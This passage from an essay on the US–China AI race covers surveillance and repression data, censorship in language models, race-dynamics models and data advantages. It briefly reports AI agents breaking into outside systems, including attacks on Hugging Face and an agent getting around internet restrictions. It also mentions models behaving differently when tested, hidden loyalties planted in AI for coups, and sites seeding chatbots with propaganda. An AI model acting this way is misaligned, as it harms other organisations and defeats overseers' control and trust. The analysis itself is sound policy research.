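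Unrest in a town that buys cameras may rise or fall for other reasons, so comparing protests before and after would not be enough to show whether the purchases worked. The economists instead used the weather, which affects whether people gather but has nothing to do with local politics, to compare how readily different places protest. In prefectures that had invested heavily in face recognition, weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

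Firms that won the contracts released about 49% more software products over the following two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Unrest led to purchases that reduced later unrest and made the suppliers more capable. Repression seems to have encouraged innovation in this industry, although many Western writers once expected it to do the opposite.

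The study's protest data come from GDELT, which depends on news reports and will miss protests that censors kept out of the news, so censorship may explain some of the apparent calm. The study also measured local protests rather than the survival of the regime. It examined cameras and image recognition, which China bought without leading the world in AI. The results therefore describe what AI has already done for the Party, and a foreign lead in AGI would not undo that.

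*The Digital Dictators* (2020), by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, reports that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017. Those that survived had used significantly more digital repression, on average, than those that collapsed. This is a correlation, and rich, well-organised regimes may be better both at surviving and at buying the software used for repression.

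Surveillance has not made protest in China impossible. In November 2022, crowds in several cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns in view of the cameras. Police later tracked down many of the protesters, but the government dropped the lockdown policy within weeks of the protests.

There is good evidence that AI can help a regime watch its people, but very little yet that it can do the regime's fighting. The claim that AI could make a regime permanent, rather than just help it manage protest, depends on technology that nobody has built. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* acknowledges that every totalitarian regime that lasted for decades eventually fell, and it relies on future inventions to explain why the next one might not. The fear still deserves consideration, because supporters of racing are arguing about AI far more capable than a camera network, but the historical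 record cannot settle whether they are right.

### Selling surveillance abroad

The same four economists asked whether China's surveillance technology spreads repression to other countries. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), they compiled a database of international deals in AI and other advanced technologies, including 201 Chinese and 128 American export deals for face recognition. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. This pattern did not appear in American AI exports or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies.

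Those governments bought more cameras in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions. The buyers may already have been turning more repressive and bought the cameras for that reason. The paper claims only that the trade may be helping autocracy to spread.

Advocates tend to put it more strongly. Frederick and Denton (2023), in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, write that China maintains 296 "surveillance relationships" in 96 countries. One example they give is Ecuador, where Huawei helped build a network of more than 4,000 cameras for the police and intelligence services. But Ecuador elects its governments, and a count of relationships doesn't show how buyers used the technology. A city may want cameras because its murder rate has doubled, and later use them for other purposes.

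American companies sell surveillance technology too. The political scientist Steven Feldstein found in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. More than half of the advanced democracies he examined used such systems. If American firms led by a wider margin, some governments that now buy from Huawei would buy from them instead. Whether that protected anyone's liberty would depend on the conditions of sale, and Washington could impose those on American exports without reaching AGI first.

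### Censorship in language models

A Chinese lead might also spread Chinese censorship, because people in other countries would get more of their information from Chinese models. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu repeatedly asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3% of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and less accurate.

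Training data could explain part of the difference, since the Chinese internet is censored. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the questions in both Chinese and English. Chinese models censored more than American ones in English too, and the gap between the two countries' models was larger than the gap between the languages. This suggests that developers built in much of the censorship deliberately, as one would expect given China's rules on generative AI.

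The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The Center has an obvious interest in this result, but Pan and Xu reached a similar conclusion.

Russia's models have had less attention. In a small audit in January 2026, the Ukrainian group Policy Genome asked several chatbots seven questions about Russia's war against Ukraine. Yandex's assistant Alice mostly repeated the Kremlin's account when asked in Russian and mostly declined to answer when asked in English.

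In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. They asked about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations and looked for refusals and for answers that left out important facts. Every group of models censored something, but companies mostly tailored the censorship to their domestic audience. A Kenyan who asks a Chinese model about Kenyan politics may therefore notice nothing wrong, but is more likely to get a distorted answer about Taiwan.

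Many of the leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them. For now, this makes it easier for foreigners to remove Chinese censorship from a Chinese model than for Chinese citizens to remove it from their internet. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. But most users will never alter a model, and a Chinese company that took a commanding lead might stop publishing its weights.

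### From repression at home to repression abroad

A government that represses its own people may only want foreigners to leave it alone. Places where Beijing has already gained power over people used to more freedom can help predict what it would do with a decisive lead.

Hong Kong is the clearest case. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, and within a year the authorities had arrested most of the leading opposition politicians and forced the newspaper *Apple Daily* to close. The law also covers acts abroad by people who have never lived in Hong Kong. Since 2023 Hong Kong police have offered HK$1 million rewards for information leading to the arrest of particular activists in exile.

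The Party also pursues its critics overseas. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 1,219 cases between 2014 and 2024 in which governments physically attacked, detained or deported people beyond their borders. It attributed 272 of them to China, more than to any other state. AI makes this work easier. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for protests in Western countries. According to OpenAI, the users claimed to be sending the results to Chinese security services.

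China's record supports a narrower fear than the one Aschenbrenner describes. Beijing regards both Hong Kong and Taiwan as its own territory, and Taiwan's 23 million people have the most to lose from a Chinese military lead. Abroad, it has mostly pursued Uyghurs, Tibetans, exiled dissidents and others it considers its own. It has not tried to impose one-party rule on Brazil or Kenya, and it trades readily with democracies that don't interfere with its interests.

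However, nobody knows how a government would behave with power it has never had. Beijing may show restraint towards distant countries because it does not care how they govern themselves, or only because it lacks the means to interfere. Its repression at home would therefore extend worldwide only if AI gave China control over distant countries and the Party then cared how they were governed. There is little evidence for the second condition. A Chinese government that controlled the world's most powerful AI might still demand that foreign newspapers and universities stop criticising it, which would be a serious loss of liberty even if those countries otherwise governed themselves.

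Russia needs a separate judgement, because its record suggests a greater threat to liberty abroad than its abilities do. It has recently used force to bring foreigners under its surveillance. In the parts of Ukraine that it occupies, Russian forces have searched people's phones at "filtration" checkpoints, pressed residents to take Russian passports and routed internet traffic through Russian networks. Russian companies have also sold equipment modelled on SORM, the state's interception system, to several neighbouring countries. The past decade gives more reason to fear that Russia would use a lead to impose its system by conquest than that China would.

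Russia has no company at the frontier of AI. Amodei does not name it in his ranking of threats, and he considers non-democracies without such companies a "fundamentally different and lesser risk" than China. Russia does more with other countries' models than with its own. A network of websites known as Pravda publishes millions of pro-Kremlin articles a year, apparently so that chatbots will pick up their claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* put the figure at about 5% and suggested that the chatbots mostly erred on obscure questions for which they could find no better source.

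Neither problem calls for a race to AGI. Ukraine needs weapons now, and an American company can filter the Pravda sites out of its searches whether or not it leads its rivals. An official who names Russia alongside China as a reason to race is combining Russia's conduct with China's capabilities into an opponent that does not exist.

### Whether a Chinese victory would be much worse

Some people who worry about losing control of AI have begun to question whether it matters much who wins the race. Their argument has appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many researchers and amateurs discuss AI risks. It has two parts, which are easy to confuse.

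The first argument concerns AI that escapes control. The Chinese Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power, and an AI with its own goals would be one. On this argument, the determination to stay in charge that critics dislike in the Party is a reason to trust it to stop such a system. The Party already has a hand in managing large technology companies. The US government, by contrast, might act only after a whistleblower or a public scandal forced it to.

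Chernobyl is the usual example of how authoritarian rule can suppress warnings of danger. Officials in an authoritarian state have strong reasons to hide bad news from their superiors. An engineer who found a dangerous fault could warn only his superiors, and if they ignored him, he could not safely go to a newspaper. Both points seem right to outsiders, but neither shows which government would notice a dangerous fault in time.

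The second part concerns AI that does what its owners want. Opponents of the race argue that an American victory would also concentrate power, in a president or a few company heads, and that foreigners have no good reason to expect generosity from either. The United States is already very rich and shares its wealth unevenly, even among its own citizens. Some of these opponents say they would still choose an American victory over a Chinese one, but as the less bad of two bad outcomes.

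One reply is that a state is different from the people running it. Americans can replace a president within four years, while Chinese citizens who dislike Xi Jinping have no similar way to remove him. Another reply is that the Party could use AI to enforce loyalty among its own officials, which would block the usual way such regimes change. Both replies are good as long as American elections still decide who controls the AI.

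A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* suggests that much of the quarrel comes down to which danger people think likelier, loss of control or lasting authoritarian rule. A little arithmetic shows why. Let *c* be the chance that humans keep control of advanced AI, *a* the chance that liberty survives if a democracy wins, and *b* the chance that it survives if an authoritarian state wins. If *c* is the same whoever wins, a democratic victory improves liberty's chances by

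*c* × (*a* − *b*).

Someone who sets *c* at 0.9, *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.2 gets an improvement of 0.54, which would justify considerable effort. Someone who sets them at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 gets 0.09. Nobody has measured these numbers, but the formula separates disagreements that people often treat as one. Tegmark mostly disputes *c*, because he thinks companies will build AGI before anyone can control it. The LessWrong argument is that *a* and *b* are closer than Americans suppose. Racing might also lower *c*. A democracy could then raise its chance of winning and still leave liberty worse off.

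### If the winner stops being a democracy

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against *a* by applying the assumption that motivates the race to the winning country itself. If superintelligence is powerful enough to overcome any foreign army, whoever controls it can also overcome their own country's army, courts and legislature. A democracy that won the race would have created a position, in its government or in a company, from which one person could end that democracy.

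Suppose a president loses an election and the supreme court orders him to leave. In the past, the order would have worked because soldiers, police officers and civil servants expected one another to follow it, and a president whom they all ignored would have had no power. But if he controls AI systems that run the drones, read the messages and manage the payments, he needs only those systems to obey him, and nobody can enforce the court's lawful order.

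Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how this could happen, even in established democracies. It identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. They could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves rather than to the law, build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then adopt, or keep the most dangerous AI abilities for themselves. Hidden loyalties are particularly troubling because a legislature might approve a military AI system in good faith and discover the loyalty only when the coup began.

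Amodei accepts much of this. He fears having too few "fingers on the button", because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally keep armies out of domestic politics. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and might have a branch of government other than the executive supervise fully autonomous weapons. He also sees a gap in existing law, since the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation on public streets, which mattered little when nobody could listen to them all.

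Fisher supports racing more firmly in *Liberty by Design* but reaches a similar position. He calls the contest with China existential, but says that if the US government automates its army and executive without strengthening its checks and balances, its leaders will gain so much power that Americans "may never be free again".

Aschenbrenner replies that this is a reason to choose the controller carefully. In another essay in his series, he argues that a government project, with a military chain of command and oversight by Congress and the courts, would be much safer than a company whose chief executive answered to almost nobody. He notes that American checks and balances have lasted more than two centuries and survived the invention of nuclear weapons. Divided powers should also make plots harder to organise, because more people can refuse or expose a would-be dictator.

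History gives this reply some support. *Democracy and Development* (2000), by Adam Przeworski and colleagues, found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. The United States is several times richer than that. Wealth is no guarantee, since elected leaders in some fairly rich countries, including Turkey, have since dismantled many of the limits on their power. Still, almost all of the countries that were rich democracies in 1950 have remained democracies.

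More recently, elections, courts and a divided government restrained a president in South Korea, as supporters of a democratic lead say they do. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got into the building to vote 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

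The court also found that the legislators had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police officers carried out their orders passively. Some troops plainly did not want to be there, whereas obedient machines would have sealed the building. Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison with AI because a president cannot use them to arrest legislators, and the US Air Force still needs thousands of people to maintain and guard them. Every democracy in Przeworski's data had rulers who needed human soldiers. The evidence that institutions protect liberty comes from a world in which rulers needed people to carry out their orders, and AI might remove that need.

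This leaves *a* higher than *b*, though by less than the historical record suggests. A legislature that can summon generals and inspect AI systems before they are powerful enough to defy it has a chance to spread control among many people. China's National People's Congress has no such chance because it cannot refuse the Party. But the United States has this advantage only if Congress uses its powers in time, which is hard to do if every limit is treated as a handicap in the race.

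The evidence is less comforting for people outside the winning country. *Current Affairs* accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations", in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. After 1945 the United States helped rebuild West Germany and Japan as democracies and returned power to elected governments. But during the Cold War it also made 64 covert attempts to replace foreign governments, and backed authoritarian forces in 44 of them, according to Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018).

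Brazilians lived under military rule for 21 years after officers overthrew their elected president in 1964. The United States had prepared a naval task force to support the coup. American voters knew little about such operations at the time, and Congress did not investigate them seriously until 1975.

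## How a gap in values makes a race less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models mathematically how fear of a rival's victory leads competitors to take risks. The model is small enough to work through by hand, and later researchers have changed its assumptions to see which results still hold.

### A model of a race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

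A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Some people might prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but the model leaves them out.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give two reasons why enmity may be high. The competitors may be bitter rivals, or the technology may give the winner a great deal of power over the loser. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. A race to build a better fighter jet would justify little risk even against a bitter rival, because the loser would be only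 slightly worse off. An official who expects AGI to bring world domination, and expects China to use it for dictatorship, has both reasons for high enmity.

### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it a payoff of almost *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the laggard values that outcome at 1 − *e*. The laggard therefore cuts its safety and overtakes if

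*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can prevent this by choosing a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, and Emery-Xu and colleagues derive it again as a special case of a more general model. For a lead of 0.2, it gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
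|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |

When enmity is 0.4 and the leader chooses complete safety, the laggard can cut its own safety to just under 0.8 and win with a payoff of almost 0.8. It would do so, because letting the leader win would give it only 0.6. Once the leader has lowered its safety to 0.5, the laggard gets at most 0.3 whether it overtakes or not, so it has nothing to gain by trying.

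The same team wins at all three levels of enmity, but with greater enmity it gives up more safety to win, and its expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.2. In this model, the race is dangerous because teams believe a rival's victory would be intolerable, which is also the argument that supporters of racing make.

They could answer that a rival's success may really be as bad as a disaster, in which case the leader is right to prefer a 20% chance of success to none. But at an enmity of 0.4, both teams would do better if the laggard agreed to let the leader finish with complete safety. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.5, and the laggard would get 0.6 instead of 0.3. At an enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to agree unless the leader offers it something more.

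### What the teams know

The two teams above know everything about each other. Armstrong and colleagues call this case public information and compare it with two others. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With no information, a team does not know even its own capability, which can happen when nobody knows how hard the technology will be to build.

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If *μ* is large, skill usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

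| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks in case their rival is weak too. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, where a small cut in safety could change the winner. Adding teams usually raises the risk. If *μ* and enmity are both 1 and capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises it from 67% to 83%.

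The table in *Racing to the Precipice* supports the claim that knowing something about capability is more dangerous than knowing nothing. But when enmity is low and skill matters less, two teams are safer if they can see each other's capability than if each knows only its own. This is a weaker result than the claim in the summary, for which the paper is often remembered, that more information means more danger.

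Emery-Xu and colleagues weaken the claim further. In the original model the highest score always wins, but in theirs a team can be ahead and still lose through bad luck. Decisiveness is their term for how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners does little for a team's chances, so both teams stay careful. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, which sets enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous kind at about the point where a team with a 0.2 lead in score would win 77% of the time.

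The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but offered no proof. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

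Decisiveness tends to rise as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans knew roughly what they had to do and were spending heavily in secret. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would be safest early on and most dangerous near the end.

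Even that advice depends on the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms adjust their speed over time, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The result about enmity is more robust than the one about information, since Emery-Xu and colleagues find that greater enmity never makes states more careful, whatever they know about each other.

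### Testing the assumptions

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Yet AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, although nobody had won a race to AGI. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, both sides took fewer precautions, because each got less of the benefit of its own care. If the race was also highly decisive, the risk could approach its maximum while enmity was still low. The original model therefore understates the risk by counting only the winner's precautions, though it may overstate the risk by assuming a single prize, since a country that could recover from coming second would have less to fear from a rival's success.

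The model also assumes that every gain in safety slows development by the same amount. Some precautions slow it much less. A company that trains its AI to follow instructions more reliably gets a product that is both safer and easier to sell, so competition gives it no reason to stop. Many later models still assume a trade-off between safety and speed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, a country that races accepts less safety for a better chance of winning. Because these models assume the trade-off, their agreement that racing is dangerous is weak evidence that developers face it.

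Safety research can even increase the total risk of disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version available to each state has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both can hold back. If safety research lowers that chance to below about 17%, both states deploy it, and the total risk can rise. At higher levels of enmity, states are more likely to deploy the dangerous version anyway, so the same research is more likely to reduce the risk.

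The original model gives every team the same fixed enmity, but real governments fear one another to different degrees. If the two teams' enmities differ, the rule for the leader's safety uses the laggard's enmity, because the laggard decides whether to overtake. The leader will follow the rule as long as it prefers winning at that level of safety to letting the laggard win. If the United States is ahead of China, how safely it can build AI without being overtaken therefore depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory.

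American statements can increase that fear. When Aschenbrenner says the Chinese Communist Party's survival is at stake, a Party official who believes him has an enmity close to 1. Aschenbrenner would offer guarantees of non-interference only after both sides had cut back on safety. The guarantees would do more good earlier in the race, if Beijing believed them.

Political systems may also affect how much care each side takes. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that democracies tend to take more care than autocracies to avoid casualties in war, and suppose that they would also mind an AI disaster more. In that case an autocracy cuts more corners, which gives supporters of racing some reason to prefer a democratic winner. But a democracy racing against an autocracy also cuts more corners than it would against another democracy. The researchers assumed this difference in caution and did not measure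 it in AI developers.

The models differ on whether fear of a disaster restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each country expects the same danger whether it or its rival deploys. Waiting doesn't make a country safer, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision to deploy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research keeps advancing. Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, and the firms are more likely to slow down when the risk of disaster is greater. Which model fits better depends partly on whether a country that waits can expect its rival to wait too.

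### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

The model covers only AI accidents. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to being overtaken, to war, and to losing control of AI. Enmity between the rivals makes each of these dangers worse.

At most one country can win the race, and it may not be the United States. Supporters of racing will say that this is why the United States should hurry. The danger of losing is an argument against racing only if China's plans depend on America's, in which case the American effort may draw China into the race and bring about the defeat it is meant to prevent.

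War could start in several ways. A weaker state, short of time in a crisis, might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge, but Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating part of the decision. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could disagree about which of them was stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

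A government might also attack to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that attacking China or the United States would be extremely dangerous because both have nuclear weapons. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A government that saw a rival's AI improving rapidly, and believed the rival would use it to rule the world, might take a similar risk. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States could already end up at war.

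Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time and money for safety research and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to collaborate on it. The least careful developer may determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not automatically stop the other projects, although few of them could afford the computing power that the leading companies use.

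These dangers are hard to compare because nobody has good estimates of how likely they are. No country has gone to war over AI, and no AI has permanently escaped its developers' control. Experts still take loss of control seriously. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. He argues that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment, whereas a country with a rival close behind would risk being overtaken if it slowed down.

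The original model supports him. At an enmity of 0.4, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 lets the leader choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero. If enmity stays the same, a larger lead never raises the risk.

But the steps a country takes to build a lead may frighten its rival. Suppose export controls and talk of victory raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but also raise the laggard's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader then has to take more risk despite its larger lead, and its safety falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

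In Stafford and colleagues' model, some leads make a race more dangerous. When enmity is high, a laggard with a reasonable chance of success may deploy a technology it barely understands, because waiting would probably mean losing. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a safer version. A race between equals can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. The danger passes if the laggard falls so far behind that it gives up, or if it does not much mind losing. A lead meant to improve safety therefore has to be large enough to discourage the laggard, and the race may become more dangerous before the lead grows that large.

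Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack while the United States pulls ahead. It also requires the United States to be able to pressure China into accepting safety rules, or else to disarm it with tolerable losses. And the US government would have to want to use its lead for safety. They say the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

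This last problem would remain under a more cautious president. A lead makes AI safer only if somebody decides to stop racing and use the extra time for safety. Officials would have to make that decision when AI was improving fastest, probably without knowing exactly how far behind the rival was. People who had spent years arguing that every month mattered would find it hard to give up several months of their lead.

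Tegmark makes a more basic objection in *The Hopium Wars*, his reply to Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies. He argues that the strategy is against American interests whatever one thinks of China, because only machines would win an AGI race. He thinks nobody is close to knowing how to control AGI, so a few extra months would not help the coalition. He wants each government to impose safety standards on its own companies for its own protection, and countries to compete to build AI tools that people can control.

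In the model's terms, Tegmark doubts that a team can reach a safety level near 1 just by going more slowly. If he is right, a larger lead mainly changes which country loses control. Aschenbrenner's lead would be worth having if the remaining problems are ordinary engineering faults that testers could find in six months. But testing has become less reliable. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

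### Whether developers trade safety for speed

There is some evidence that AI companies give up safety measures under competition. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press coverage cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, never provided all of the computing power. Several safety researchers left leading companies that year, saying that release dates were taking priority over safety.

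In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule in the original model, in which a developer can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. The change shows that Anthropic was no longer willing to promise to stop while its rivals carried on, but it does not show that the company released a dangerous system.

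However, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work later in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

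Each company had competitors that could use the time to catch up, so these pauses are evidence against the idea that competition always forces developers to keep going. But the companies paused after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, whereas the Anthropic pledge was meant to work before anything went wrong. By the time they paused, the danger was public, and continuing could have driven away customers or brought in regulators.

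The companies' closest competitors were also American. If OpenAI pauses and Anthropic overtakes it, OpenAI loses money and prestige, but its managers are unlikely to think liberty has ended. The model predicts more caution when enmity is this low. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed pausing would let a dictatorship dominate the world.

The atomic bomb is a better test of that case. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that some scientists remained worried until the first test. They attribute the decision to press ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. Yet the project, which that fear had helped to start, continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the test took place that July. The United States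 was still at war with Japan, but Japan was not close to building a bomb.

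## Whether weaker privacy produces better AI

Many people who favour racing also think privacy is a handicap in it. *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, a WIRED article by the technologist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, opens with the usual argument before disputing it: AI needs ever more data, China can gather it without the limits that democracies impose, and Western privacy is therefore "a luxury we cannot afford". Matt Pottinger and David Feith, who served in Trump's first administration, went further in an article that CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, carries on its website. They argued that Beijing could hobble its economic rivals just by keeping the data of 1.4 billion Chinese people to itself.

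Weaker privacy would give China better AI only if the country collects more data than democracies do and its developers can use it. The data must also suit the systems that matter in the race, and adding more of it must improve those systems.

### Who has more data

Having "more data" can mean several things. In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), the China analyst Matt Sheehan compared the United States and China on five of them, using ratings he called relatively subjective.

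| Kind of advantage | What it means | Who led in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many people the data cover | Mixed: Chinese companies grew faster at home, American ones reached more people worldwide |
| Depth | How much of each person's life the data cover | China |
| Quality | How accurate the data are, and whether a computer can read them | United States |
| Diversity | How varied the people and languages are | United States |
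| Access | How much data developers can get from streets and other public places | China |

WeChat, the main Chinese messaging app, had 1.1 billion users at the time, while Facebook had 2.3 billion. China had more detailed data about each user because people in its cities used their phones to pay for meals, hire bicycles and book appointments. Of China's two clear advantages, only its access to data from public places depended heavily on state surveillance. But Sheehan noted that many cameras had no AI and that cities often couldn't store the footage properly or combine it with other records.

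### Who may use it

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, points out that China's data laws restrict its AI developers too. Under China's 2024 technical guidance on generative AI, developers should get consent before training on personal information. Users should also be able to opt out of having their chats used for training, and reach that setting in no more than four clicks.

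Chinese companies also guard their data from one another. In December 2025, ByteDance launched an assistant on a ZTE phone that could operate other companies' apps for the phone's owner. Within days, WeChat and several other apps restricted it, and ByteDance scaled it back.

China's government wants data to move more freely. It has designated data a "factor of production", alongside land, labour and capital, as the Trivium China Podcast explains. It was also the first government to create official markets for data, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China’s AI Strategy* (2025). Beijing would have little reason to build these markets if companies could already get all the data they wanted. But a company that works for the police can get data that its competitors cannot buy.

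### Government data and face recognition

Developers train face-recognition software on many pictures of each person, taken from different angles and in different light, until it can match different pictures of the same face. Street cameras supply such pictures in bulk, and police databases may supply the names.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, three of the economists who studied cameras and protest in China, also tested whether government data help companies. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), they identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then counted the software products each firm registered with the government before and after its first contract.

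A police contract also brings money, prestige and political connections, so a comparison of firms with and without one would not isolate the effect of data. The economists therefore compared two groups of police contractors. One group had its first contract in places with an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person, which the paper calls data-rich. The other had its first contract in places below the median, called data-scarce. The effect of the extra data is then

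(change in output after a data-rich contract) − (change in output after a data-scarce contract).

Over three years this came to about 1.9 extra commercial products per firm, or 20.2% of the firms' output before the contract. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. The firms also released 2.9 more products for government customers, a 51.9% increase, so police work did not crowd out commercial work.

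Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. The result also held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they looked only at firms whose first contract came from outside their home province. Allowing for local wealth and contract value made little difference.

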